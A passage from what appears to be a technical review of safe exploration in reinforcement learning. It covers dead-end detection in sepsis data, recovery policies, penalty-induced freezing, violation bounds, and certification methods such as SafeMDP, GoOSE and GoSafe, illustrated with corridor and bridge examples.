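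They first tried the method on a grid called LifeGate, where the agent has to reach a "life gate" without knowing where the dangers are. Part of the grid is a dead-end region. Inside it, the agent can still choose its moves and may wander for a random number of steps, but it ends up at a "death gate". Besides the auxiliary values above, the agent learns a second set of values from a reward of +1 for a good ending. These estimate the highest achievable chance of success. A state looks like a dead end if its auxiliary value is close to −1 and its second value is low. Before training had fully converged, thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 separated most dead ends from the rest of the grid. Warnings are most useful in the cells just outside the region, where the agent may have its last chance to turn back.

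The hospital data covered 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 1,881 of them died. Each time step lasted four hours, and each treatment combined one of five doses of fluid with one of five doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. A neural network summarised each patient's history as a state, and two others estimated the two sets of values. The tests used a fifth of the patients, who were left out of the training data.

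The method marked as harmful more than 12% of the treatments given to patients in the last day before they died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It classified 2.7% of these patients as already in a dead end up to 48 hours before death. About a third of them stayed under the most serious warning for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. The estimated values began to drop sharply four to eight hours before the first warning.

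These results show that the values predict death, but they are weaker evidence that the patients were beyond saving. The most serious warning started at an estimated minimum death risk of 25%, whereas death is certain from a true dead end. The records also count some cases in which the patient asked to stop treatment as deaths, so a state may look hopeless because treatment ended there. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method at another hospital or have clinicians review its warnings, and they caution against treating a warning as a true dead end. According to the project page *safety critical offline rl*, a 2023 follow-up estimates the whole distribution of outcomes instead of the average, so it flags dangerous states earlier and lets users choose how cautious the system should be.

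### Recovery policies and the beginner on a narrow road

A designer can give the agent a second policy that takes over when danger is near. In Recovery RL, a method from 2021, a task policy learns to maximize reward and a recovery policy learns only to avoid failure. A safety critic, a network trained on past failures, estimates the risk of each action the task policy proposes. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

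The critic's risk estimate depends on which policy it assumes will act from then on. Recovery RL estimates the risk of failure if the task policy stays in control. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a beginner who drives off a narrow road several times, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous and never drives on one again. The beginner then has no chance to discover that the road is safe for a better driver.

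On a bridge one cell wide, a task policy that moves at random has at least a 50% chance of failing after its first step onto the bridge. Even a policy that heads straight across but makes random moves 10% of the time fails on about 66% of crossings if the bridge is 20 cells long. A critic that estimates risk under either policy will rule out the bridge at any reasonable threshold. That is a mistake if moves are reliable, because an agent on the first cell can always step back, so its risk under a good recovery policy is zero.

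Zhang and colleagues therefore train the critic to estimate the risk of the proposed action if the recovery policy takes over afterwards. The best recovery policy has the lowest possible risk in every state, so any action that passes the old test also passes the new one, and the agent is allowed to explore at least as much of the map. The new critic differs from the old one much as Q-learning differs from SARSA on the cliff. It ignores the agent's own mistakes, which would be dangerous if the recovery policy didn't prevent them.

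They also prove that a suitable threshold keeps the agent out of dead ends if moves are reliable, the critic is exact and every dead end leads to failure within H steps. Their critic discounts future failures by a factor γ per step, so a dead end has a risk value of at least $\gamma^{H-1}$, while a safe state has a value of zero. A threshold of $\gamma^H$ on the risk of actions therefore separates those that lead to dead ends from those that lead to safe states. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, this threshold is about 0.35. If the agent can spend much longer in a dead end before failing, the threshold has to be so low that small errors in the critic would make the agent reject safe actions.

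The experiments used Safety Gym with a stricter rule that ends the episode at the first contact with a hazard. The table compares the new method, DEA-RRL, with Recovery RL, the unconstrained algorithm SAC, and WCSAC, which learns a risk critic for the worst outcomes and subtracts a weighted penalty from the reward. A test failure is an episode that ends in a violation.

| Method | Point robot: reward | Test failures | Training failures | Four-legged robot: reward | Test failures | Training failures |
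|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 12.6 | 75% | 12,375 | 17.0 | 91% | 31,450 |
| WCSAC | 7.8 | 5.5% | 5,739 | 1.1 | 1.3% | 10,825 |
| Recovery RL | 1.2 | 7.8% | 408 | 7.0 | 22% | 546 |
| DEA-RRL | 14.1 | 3.5% | 236 | 7.0 | 4.8% | 706 |

With the point robot, DEA-RRL earned about 12 times as much reward as Recovery RL, failed less often, and intervened less. Zhang and colleagues also added each method's safety mechanism to a policy already trained with SAC in a simple environment with a fixed layout. Recovery RL's mechanism overrode the policy on 42% of steps and DEA-RRL's on 1%, and neither combination failed in 500 test episodes.

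The training failures in the table don't include those from the most damaging stage, collecting the data used to pretrain the critics. Both recovery methods learned their critics from a data set of two million steps, half from SAC's training and half from random actions, which Zhang and colleagues wanted to contain many different failures. The agent avoids failures during its own training because it learns from another agent's failures. This is worthwhile if the earlier failures happened in a simulator that resembles the real environment. The maps also contain scattered hazards and no long corridors, so the experiments support the diagnosis of excessive caution but don't test it on a bridge.

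A simpler rule is to switch to a safe policy wherever random exploration might be dangerous. The method in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (2024) learns to recognise these states. Its safe policy can be a set of fixed actions or a human supervisor. On an open field, the agent can explore freely almost everywhere. On a bridge one cell wide, every cell has fatal moves, so the safe policy controls every step and must already be able to cross.

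### Penalties that freeze the agent

Many designers subtract a large penalty from the reward after each failure. This works well at a cliff edge, where the agent can detour one row back from the edge. On a bridge, a large penalty can make the agent stay where it is.

Suppose crossing a 20-cell bridge earns a reward R, falling subtracts a penalty C, and staying put earns nothing. An agent that moves randomly 10% of the time has a 34% chance of crossing, so an attempt is worthwhile only if 0.34R exceeds 0.66C. If the penalty is more than about half the reward, the agent stays put. An agent that moves randomly only 1% of the time crosses about 90% of the time, and stays put once the penalty is about 9.5 times the reward. This applies to learners such as SARSA, whereas Q-learning does not stop trying to cross for this reason but keeps falling.

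Learned risk critics can cause the same problem by generalising from nearby failures. If a critic averaged its estimates over three-by-three blocks of cells, it would estimate a 67% risk in the middle of a bridge one cell wide, because six of the nine cells are drops. It would estimate 33% at a cliff edge and zero one row further back. The agent would learn to keep away from the cliff and would never step onto the bridge.

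WCSAC's result with the four-legged robot looks like a case of freezing. After 10,825 failures in training, its final policy seldom failed but scored only 1.1 points, compared with 17.0 for SAC. But penalties and risk critics do not always cause freezing. With a wheeled robot, WCSAC scored slightly higher than SAC and failed in 3.5% of test episodes, compared with 73% for SAC.

### How few failures are possible

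Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, proved a limit on how little damage a learner can do if it starts with no knowledge of what is safe. In their setting, each state s has an unknown cost c(s) between 0 and 1 and is unsafe if the cost exceeds a threshold τ. The agent gets a noisy reading of the cost only on arrival. The total violation over T steps adds up only the excesses:

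$$C_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\{c(s_t)-\tau,\,0\}$$

Regret here is the reward an algorithm loses relative to the best policy that never enters an unsafe state. Xiong and colleagues proved that if an algorithm's expected regret over T steps is at most T/24 on every problem, then its expected violation is at least of order $\sqrt{ST}$ on some problem with S states. Any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T meets this condition once T is large enough. With 100 states, this bound is 10,000 after a million steps and 100,000 after a hundred million, ignoring constant factors.

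The square root comes from states that are only slightly unsafe. If a state exceeds the threshold by Δ, the agent needs about 1/Δ² noisy readings to notice, and each reading adds Δ to the violation. One such state adds about 1/Δ in total, and S of them add S/Δ. The agent has time for all these readings only if S/Δ² is at most T, so the worst case is Δ = $\sqrt{S/T}$, which gives a total violation of $\sqrt{ST}$. Xiong and colleagues also present an algorithm that nearly matches this limit. It treats every state as safe until the readings show otherwise, then works backwards to find the states from which the agent cannot be sure of staying safe.

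An agent could avoid all violations by never leaving a safe starting state, but its regret would then grow in proportion to T. Keeping both regret and violation low requires an extra assumption, such as that every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed gap. The violation of Xiong and colleagues' algorithm then stops growing with T, apart from logarithmic factors, and is at most of order S/gap + S²AH², where A is the number of actions and H the length of an episode. On the deterministic bridge, such a gap makes a drop unmistakable, so the agent needs to fall at most 2L times. The general bound is much looser, and its second term alone is nine million for 30 states, four actions and 50-step episodes.

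A clear gap limits the number of failures but does not prevent the first one. To avoid any failure, the agent must know something about safety before it starts. Some researchers assume that it knows a safe action in every state, and others that it knows a safe set of states and actions. On a bridge one cell wide, knowing a safe action in every cell is enough to avoid falling, but if that action is always a step back, the agent still needs a warning about the next cell before it can go forward safely.

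## Expanding outward from a known safe region

An agent that must never fail has to judge whether a place is safe before going there, which it can do if safety changes gradually from place to place. For example, if the ground is level and this kind of ground never steepens quickly, one more step cannot lead off a cliff. Several algorithms use this reasoning to explore outward from a starting area that the designer knows to be safe. They work well in open terrain but need many more measurements in a corridor. Below a certain width, they stop at the entrance, even though an agent that kept to the middle could walk through safely.

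### How SafeMDP decides where to go

The basic rule is to try only options that can be shown to be safe from measurements of similar ones. It comes from SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm by Sui, Gotovos and colleagues for finding the best setting of a system, such as a quadrotor's controller, without trying a dangerous one. SafeOpt can jump between any two settings it has shown to be safe, but a robot on a map has to travel through the cells in between and may not be able to get back. SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extends SafeOpt to deal with both problems.

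The agent knows where each action leads, and its moves are reliable. Each state s has a safety value r(s), which must not fall below a threshold h. The agent does not know these values, but it can take a noisy measurement of r at each state it visits. It starts in a safe seed $S_0$, a set of safe states with safe paths between them. The seed can be a single state if the agent can stay there.

The agent estimates r at every state with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two states are correlated, usually based on the distance between them. Given the measurements so far, the model provides a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every state, visited or not. The agent computes the interval μ ± √β σ, where a larger β makes it more cautious, and intersects it with all earlier intervals for that state. The resulting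 interval, from $l_t(s)$ to $u_t(s)$, therefore always lies within the previous one.

To certify states it has not visited, the agent also needs a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much r can change per unit of distance. If r is at least $l_t(s')$ at a state s′, then it is at least $l_t(s') - L\,d(s,s')$ at any state s a distance d(s,s′) away. Starting from the region $\hat S_{t-1}$ that it has already cleared, the agent certifies

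$$S_t=\{s:\ l_t(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h\ \text{ for some } s'\in\hat S_{t-1}\}$$

Some of these states may lie beyond a hazard, and others may have no way back. SafeMDP therefore applies two more tests. The reachability operator $R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1})$ gives the states that the agent can enter in one move from the cleared region. The returnability operator $\bar R^{\text{ret}}(S_t,\hat S_{t-1})$ gives the states from which it can get back to that region, in any number of moves, through certified states only. The new cleared region is the set of states that pass all three tests:

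$$\hat S_t = S_t\cap R^{\text{reach}}(\hat S_{t-1})\cap \bar R^{\text{ret}}(S_t,\hat S_{t-1})$$

To choose where to measure next, the agent considers only cleared states where a result as high as the upper bound would certify at least one new state as safe. Among these, it picks the one with the widest interval, walks there by the shortest safe path and takes a measurement. It stops when no candidates remain or all their intervals are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

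### What the guarantee covers

Let $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ be the region that an agent would clear by applying the three tests over and over, if it could learn each safety value only to within ε. SafeMDP's main theorem has two parts, which hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent never enters a state below the threshold, and after finitely many measurements its cleared region satisfies

$$\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)\subseteq \hat S_t\subseteq \bar R_0(S_0)$$

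The number of measurements is at most the smallest t for which

$$\frac{t}{\beta_t\gamma_t}\ge \frac{C\,|\bar R_0(S_0)|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here C depends only on the noise, and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that t measurements could give about r. The bound grows somewhat faster than linearly with the number of states in the reachable region, and halving ε somewhat more than quadruples it, because $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$ also increase with t. If safety can change rapidly from state to state, $\gamma_t$ is larger and the agent needs more measurements.

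The theorem guarantees complete exploration only of the states that the Lipschitz rule can certify as safe. Even with perfect measurements, $\bar R_0(S_0)$ may leave out safe states that the agent could reach.

A test on Martian terrain shows what each part of the algorithm contributes. The map covered 120 by 70 metres in 1-metre cells, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The rover could climb slopes of 30 degrees, but the algorithm limited it to 25, a rise of 47 cm per step. In 525 measurements, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. A version that measured wherever it was most uncertain was also safe but covered only a small part of that area. Without the returnability test, the rover soon got stuck. Without the safety test, it crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted a forbidden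 climb.

The theorem does not cover this test, however. With 525 measurements and a 5% chance of failure, its formula for β requires intervals that extend more than 480 standard deviations to either side, which would have left the rover hardly able to move. The experiment used intervals that extend 1.4 standard deviations to either side. At that width, the model gives a step that only just passes about an 8% chance of being too steep, so the five-degree cushion probably helped. Later analyses allow much narrower intervals, but their experiments still use widths set by hand.

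### What a corridor does to the rule

Suppose the safety value is the distance to the nearest hazard, which must stay above zero. Moving one unit can change this distance by at most one unit, so L = 1. The cells are one unit apart, each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the agent uses a band of two standard errors based on the current cell alone. If the distance is m on the centre line of a corridor, the lower bound after n measurements is about $m - 2(0.5)/\sqrt n$, or $m-1/\sqrt n$. To certify the next cell, the agent needs

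$$m-\frac{1}{\sqrt n}-1>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n>\frac{1}{(m-1)^2}$$

With a margin of 1.5, certifying the next cell takes about four measurements. With 1.1 it takes about 100, and with 1.0 no number is enough. This matches the theorem, in which a corridor with margin m belongs to $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ only if ε is less than m − 1. Reducing ε from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies 1/ε² by 25, the same factor as the increase from 4 to 100 measurements. A corridor with a margin of 1.0 lies outside even $\bar R_0(S_0)$, so the method cannot reach it, although it is safe.

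The agent is right to stop, given what it knows. As in the island navigation grid, an agent cannot tell from a distance of 1 which moves are safe, so one that follows this rule never takes a step on a bridge one cell wide. On a bridge three cells wide, the centre line has a margin of 2, and one or two measurements per cell are enough.

A finer grid can make the corridor passable again. If the agent moves only a distance d at a time, the rule subtracts d instead of 1, and the number of measurements per cell falls to about $1/(m-d)^2$. The table gives this number, rounded up.

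| Margin on the centre line | Steps of 1 | Steps of 0.5 | Steps of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.0 | no number suffices | 4 | 2 |
| 0.6 | no number suffices | 100 | 9 |
| 0.5 | no number suffices | no number suffices | 16 |

Smaller steps also mean more cells to certify. The total number of measurements for a given length of corridor is lowest when d is about a third of the margin, at about $6.75/m^3$ per unit of length. Halving the margin multiplies this minimum by eight. The robot must also be able to move in steps that small, which depends on its motors and not on the map.

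A smoother model also helps, but only because it assumes more. In the Mars test, SafeMDP used the Gaussian process's own interval for each unvisited cell instead of subtracting L for every step. Suppose the model starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between cells a distance d apart is $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$. The agent knows that the margin in its current cell is exactly 1.0. If the length scale ℓ is one cell, the two-standard-deviation interval for the next cell runs from −0.98 to 2.20, so the agent stays where it is. If ℓ is five cells, the interval runs from 0.58 to 1.38, so the agent moves on. It has the same data about the bridge in both cases, but the longer length scale assumes that the margin changes little between neighboring cells. If the bridge ends here, that assumption is wrong and the agent walks off the edge.

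### A long boundary and one useful corridor

SafeMDP has no destination, so it measures a useless stretch of boundary as thoroughly as the one exit that matters. Suppose the agent starts in a room of 50 by 50 cells surrounded by hazards, and the only way out is a corridor ten cells long with a margin of 1.1. The room has 196 edge cells, each about one unit from the nearest hazard. An optimistic result at any of them could certify the cell beyond as safe, so they all remain candidates, and the agent always measures the one with the widest interval. By the time it has taken the 100 measurements it needs at the mouth of the corridor, it has also taken about 100 at every other edge cell, or about 19,600 in total. The corridor needs only about 1,000 more. A model that shares measurements between neighbouring cells would reduce both numbers, but the agent would still take most of its measurements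 at edge cells that don't lead out of the room.

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) addresses this with an algorithm called GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration). GoOSE is an add-on to an ordinary planner that ignores safety. The planner proposes a destination among the states that might still be safe. If GoOSE has already certified it as safe, the agent goes there. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertain states by the estimated cost of reaching the destination through them, and measures only at safe states where a measurement could help certify the best-ranked ones. It continues until it certifies the destination or rules it out.

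GoOSE also expands further than SafeMDP after each measurement, because SafeMDP adds only states one move from the cleared region. If the bound at each cell in a chain of m cells is high enough to certify the next, SafeMDP takes m − 1 rounds to clear the chain, while GoOSE takes one. A corridor is such a chain if the model can predict safety that far ahead.

Turchetta and colleagues compared the methods on terrain from 16 sites on Mars, with 64 pairs of start and goal. On average, GoOSE found its first safe path with 30.0% of the measurements that SafeMDP needed, and its exploration cost, a measure of travel, was 12.7% of SafeMDP's. The figure for SEO, an earlier method, was only 0.7%. But SEO needed more measurements than GoOSE and about five times as much computing time per step as SafeMDP, and it cannot guarantee that it will find a path if one exists. GoOSE's worst-case bound is the same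 as SafeMDP's. Knowing the goal also doesn't change the certification rule, so a corridor with a margin of 1.0 remains closed under the Lipschitz rule.

Often the agent has no destination and must find out where the rewards are. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) have the agent first expand the safe region as SafeMDP does, then look for the best policy inside it. Their bound on the first stage counts steps instead of measurements, so it includes the diameter of the decision process as a factor. A long corridor therefore raises the bound even if it is easy to certify as safe, because the agent may have to walk its length between measurements.

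The agent regularly checks whether more exploration could increase its reward, so that it doesn't have to explore the whole boundary. It plans as though every uncertified state that might be safe were safe and had the highest plausible reward, while every certified state had the lowest. If the best plan stays inside the certified region, the agent stops expanding. A more practical version multiplies the value of each step by the probability that the next state is safe. This version usually stops sooner but loses the guarantee of a nearly optimal policy.

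In a Mars simulation on a 40-by-30 grid, Wachi and Sui measured reward as a fraction of what an agent with full knowledge would collect. The practical version of their algorithm scored 0.81 and the guaranteed version 0.78. Without early stopping, the score fell to 0.49, and SafeMDP, which ignores reward, scored 0.34. None of the agents took an unsafe action. Early stopping may help less where the reward lies beyond a corridor. If the corridor has ten uncertain cells, each with an 80% chance of being safe, the practical version reduces the value of any reward beyond them to about 11%, and the agent may collect only the reward on its own side.

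### Work from 2026

The time to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with an average of the measurements taken within a distance λ of each cell. A new measurement changes only a few running totals, so the update time doesn't depend on the number of earlier measurements. On a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, the exploration phase took 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 for the early-stopping method of Wachi and Sui, which also violated the safety limit once. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified states, compared with 674 for the early-stopping method, but the grid has only 1,600 cells, and about a sixth of them are unsafe. The 1,979 therefore cannot be a count of distinct safe cells, so the claimed gain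 in coverage is in doubt.

The gain in speed makes narrow passages harder to cross. Safety values within a distance λ can differ by up to Lλ, so the error band never becomes narrower than Lλ, however many measurements the agent takes. In the corridor example with λ = 1, the lower bound approaches m − 1 instead of m, so the corridor needs a margin above 2 instead of above 1. That would also make the three-cell bridge impassable. A smaller λ reduces the problem but pools fewer measurements. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method expands more cautiously and needs more iterations.

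SafeMDP and the methods based on it also assume that the agent knows where its actions lead. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) drops this assumption. Its agent knows which states are forbidden but has only an uncertain model, which lists several possible results for each action. A feasible zone is a set of allowed states and actions in which every possible result leaves the agent with another action in the set, so the zone contains no dead ends.

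In each round, the agent finds the largest feasible zone under its current model, tries everything in it, and deletes from the model any possible results that did not happen. It also deletes possible results outside the zone that would require the dynamics to change faster than a known Lipschitz constant allows. The next zone can be larger because the agent has fewer possible results to guard against. The process ends when neither the zone nor the model changes. Yang and colleagues prove that a zone can grow only if data from inside it rule out a possible result outside it, which requires some form of continuity. They also show that making every justified deletion is NP-hard, so their algorithm makes only those that are easy to find.

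The agent reached all of the truly feasible zone in eight rounds when it controlled an object only by accelerating and braking. It reached 96% with a steered vehicle near an obstacle, but only 52% with a pendulum. These problems were small and discretised, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) certifies whole policies instead of individual states. The agent draws several possible models of its dynamics from a Gaussian process. A policy qualifies only if its expected cost per episode stays below the limit, minus an allowance for error, under every sampled model. The agent runs the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that qualify and visit enough uncertain states. When no safe policy would be informative enough, the agent stops exploring.

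With high probability, every policy that the agent runs meets the cost limit, and the final one is nearly optimal among those it can reach by gradual changes from a safe starting policy. Policies can have corridors too, since changing one good policy into another may mean passing through others that barely meet the limit. Vignola and colleagues point out that a smaller allowance can join regions that a larger one separates, but it requires more sampled models. The theory also requires one of those models to be very accurate. With episodes of 100 steps, four state variables, costs of at most 1 per step, random disturbances of 0.1 and a starting policy 1 unit below its cost limit, that model must match the true dynamics to within about five millionths.

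The experiments needed far fewer samples than the theory requires. Another experiment used a version with neural networks on a remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres. Starting from recorded driving data, the car improved on its initial policy and kept collision costs within the limit, while a version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs during training. This result is encouraging evidence that the approach works on hardware, but the theorem does not cover neural networks, and a car avoiding one obstacle has more room than one in a corridor.

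A designer may also want to collect data at the boundary without letting the policy change in the field. In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained a fixed policy in a simulator to do this. An agent rewarded only for being at the edge of the known region could stop there, so they added a reward for moving along the edge. In a two-dimensional navigation test, the agent followed the edge and still headed for its goal. They gave it the map of uncertainty, so the test shows that the reward produces the intended movement, but not that an agent can find the edge safely. Following the whole boundary is also inefficient if only one exit matters.

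### When the assumptions fail

All these methods need an assumed limit on how quickly safety or the dynamics can change. The agent may certify a hazard as safe if this limit is too low, or hardly explore if it is too high. In the acceleration task of Yang and colleagues, the true Lipschitz constant was 1.73. With an assumed value of 1.90, the agent still reached 100% of the feasible zone. With 2.00, it stopped near the start and reached only 1.08%, because data from inside the small early zone no longer ruled out enough possibilities outside it for the zone to keep growing.

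Yang and colleagues advise starting with an overestimate of the constant and lowering it until exploration works, without going below the true value. But an agent that does not know the true value may learn that its estimate is too low only by failing. They also describe how to estimate the constant from recorded data, but data from gentle ground are a poor guide to rougher ground further on. Turchetta and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their Mars experiments by fitting their model's smoothness to 1,000 noisy measurements from random places across each map. They suggest that such measurements could come from satellite images, which is reasonable for Mars, but a robot inside a collapsed building would have no such survey.

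The seed matters almost as much. If it contains an unsafe state, the agent may fail before it has learned anything, and the guarantee no longer holds. If it is too small, the agent may be unable to expand it. When Yang and colleagues halved the range of states in which the agent knew the dynamics exactly at the start, its final coverage fell from 100% to 0.44%. The seed's location also matters, because an agent that starts on a one-cell bridge may be unable to certify a single step, while one that starts in a wide room can at least explore the room. Wherever the seed is, expansion covers only the safe region connected to it.

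Finally, the agent's measurements must show signs of the hazard before the agent reaches it. Suppose the SafeMDP rover measures the height of the ground under its wheels on a flat plateau that ends in a sheer drop of 20 m, so all its measurements up to the edge are the same. Under the settings in the Mars test, the height change over a 1 m step has a standard deviation of about 0.9 m before any measurements, which puts the drop more than 20 standard deviations from the expected change. Measuring a run of level ground makes the drop even less likely under the model. The rover predicts another level step and drives over the edge. A Lipschitz constant large enough to allow for the drop would prevent the fall, but the rover could not then certify any step as safe, even in the middle of the plateau.

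*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* gives a discontinuous safety value as a case where no algorithm can ensure safety without prior knowledge. A cliff can cause such a discontinuity, but a rover can still avoid it if a sensor measures the distance to the edge. That distance falls by at most one metre for each metre travelled, however steep the drop, so a Lipschitz constant of L = 1 is always correct and the rover can detect the edge in time to stop. Before relying on outward expansion, a designer therefore needs to check whether the measured quantity changes gradually on the way to every hazard, not just whether the terrain looks smooth.

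## Safe regions with no safe path between them

An agent that expands outward from a seed can explore only the safe region connected to that seed. If the best state or setting lies in a separate safe region, more measurements alone will not be enough to reach it.

### Why more measurements do not help

SafeOpt, the optimiser on which SafeMDP builds, has this limitation even with a single setting to choose. *BOATS* (Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues, 2024) used it to tune controllers that damp pressure oscillations in gas-turbine combustors, and included a made-up example to show where it fails. The setting can take any value from 0 to 16, but only 0.5–9 and 12.5–15 are safe. The aim is to minimise an objective, and the best setting is 14. SafeOpt started in the lower safe interval and found the best setting there, but never reached the upper one. According to the example's formulas, the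 best setting in the lower interval is about 7.5, where the objective is about 101, compared with about −155 at 14.

The expansion rule makes this inevitable. A safe point with margin m certifies every point within a distance m/L, and if the Lipschitz constant L is correct, the ball they form contains no hazard. A ball is connected, so a safe path leads from its centre to every point inside it. As the agent adds balls, these paths link every certified point back to the start. The agent can therefore never certify a point that has no safe path from the start, even with perfect measurements. More samples near 9 only make the agent more certain that the gap is unsafe.

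*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) therefore claims only to find the best setting within the set that repeated expansion can reach. A search can also stop early when there is no real gap between safe regions. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which deals with mobile networks, notes that a poor starting set and cautious exploration can together keep the optimiser where it began. Smaller steps or better sensors may solve this, but they cannot remove a real gap.

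### Gaps between settings and gaps on the ground

SafeOpt could go straight from 7.5 to 14 in the next trial, and avoids 14 only because it has not established that 14 is safe. A robot on an island would have to cross the channel even if it had established that the far shore was safe. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) tests reachability and returnability as SafeMDP does, but allows for random movements. The far island fails both tests, however much information the agent has about it.

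When the next trial does not have to be near earlier ones, the simplest remedy is to relax the safety test. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) accepts a setting if an optimistic estimate of its safety, μ + βσ, is high enough, where μ and σ are the model's mean and standard deviation. This lets the search move between separate safe regions. For each accepted setting to be safe with probability at least α, β must satisfy Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so β can be positive only if α is below one half. With β = 1, each trial is guaranteed only a 16% chance of being safe. A 95% guarantee needs a β of −1.64 or less, which makes the estimate pessimistic. The optimistic test therefore suits problems in which failures do little harm.

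### Testing a distant setting with a backup ready

A safer approach is to stop a bad trial before it fails. SafeOpt treats each trial as a black box that returns a reward and a safety score. But on a robot, a computer can monitor the trial as it happens and switch to another controller. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this ability to search for separate safe regions.

The computer has to know from which states a known controller can still keep the robot safe. GoSafe therefore learns about pairs, each made up of a controller setting and a starting condition, which is the robot's state when that controller takes over. It has three stages:

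1. Exploring settings. The robot always starts from its normal position, and GoSafe expands the safe settings and improves on the best one, exactly as SafeOpt does.
2. Exploring starting conditions. GoSafe varies the starting condition as well as the setting, but tries only pairs that it has certified as safe. This shows which controllers can serve as backups, and from which states.
3. Searching globally. GoSafe tries uncertified settings from anywhere in the range, starting from a state with a known backup. If the robot reaches the border of the states from which a backup is known to work, the backup takes over.

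When a global trial runs to the end without an interruption, GoSafe gains a starting point in what may be a new region, which it then explores by returning to the earlier stages. An interrupted trial might have succeeded if allowed to continue, so GoSafe may repeat it after learning to recover from more states.

The interrupted trial stays safe only if the backup takes over in time. The theory assumes continuous monitoring, but a real sensor takes readings at intervals, so the backup has to take over some distance before the border. At 50 readings a second, a pole turning at 5 radians per second moves 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, between readings. The theory also requires a starting set that is safe, movements without randomness, and correct limits on how fast safety changes with the setting and the starting condition. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial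 violates a constraint.

GoSafe is guaranteed to find the best controller, to within a chosen accuracy, only if that controller keeps the robot away from the border. If the best controller takes the robot through a state from which no known backup could recover, GoSafe interrupts it every time. GoSafe would also fail to get a robot across a strip of hazard, because the backup would take over at the edge.

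Baumann and colleagues tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor keeps a pole upright by turning the arm that carries it. GoSafe tuned two settings, and the pole and the arm each had to stay within 90 degrees of a central position. It spent 20 trials exploring settings, which is as far as SafeOpt could get, and 100 exploring starting conditions. The backup cut short most of the global trials, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never dropped in several runs of the whole algorithm. An optimiser that does not penalise failures found a similar controller after only 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but it failed 10 times in the first run and 7 in the second. The gain in reward was small for so many extra trials, and Baumann and colleagues set the width of the confidence intervals by hand. Still, the test shows that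 GoSafe can find a separate safe region on a real machine without a failure.

Exploring starting conditions becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows. The pendulum has four state variables (two angles and two speeds). With 20 values for each quantity, two settings have 400 combinations, and adding the four state variables raises this to 64 million. Baumann and colleagues suggest ending this stage early or using only one promising setting during it. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) cites a successor, GoSafeOpt, intended to make this kind of global search scale.

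### A cautious policy to fall back on

A designer may already have a safe but mediocre policy, trained in an imperfect simulator or on recorded data. Wendl and colleagues use this prior policy as a backup in an algorithm called SOOPER. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the prior policy took over after that action. The agent goes ahead only if

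$$c_{<t}+\gamma^{t}\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far, $Q_c$ is the estimate, γ is the discount factor and d is the limit. If the total is too high, the prior policy takes over. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, so the agent can do more by itself as its model of the environment improves.

The agent learns its own policy by practising in that model. A practice run ends whenever the prior policy would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the prior policy where it can do better alone. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which helps it find more policies that it can show to be safe.

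With high probability, every episode meets the limit on expected cost, and total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Unlike the result of Vignola and colleagues in the previous section, this one does not require gradual changes to connect the starting policy to the best one. But it assumes that the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than the best policy's from every state. This is a strong assumption, and a policy trained only on one island may not satisfy it on another. Even with such a prior policy, if every way across the channel breaks the cost limit, the best policy within the limit keeps the agent on the starting island.

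In five simulated tasks, the prior policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. SOOPER satisfied the safety constraint throughout training and did at least as well as any other method that also satisfied it. It also improved on a policy trained from two million recorded steps in Safety Gym. In five runs on a real remote-controlled car that had to get past three tyres, it earned about twice the prior policy's reward and satisfied the constraint throughout. These results are good evidence that a cautious policy can support safe learning on hardware, but the tasks were not designed to test separate safe regions.

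### Practising on similar ground

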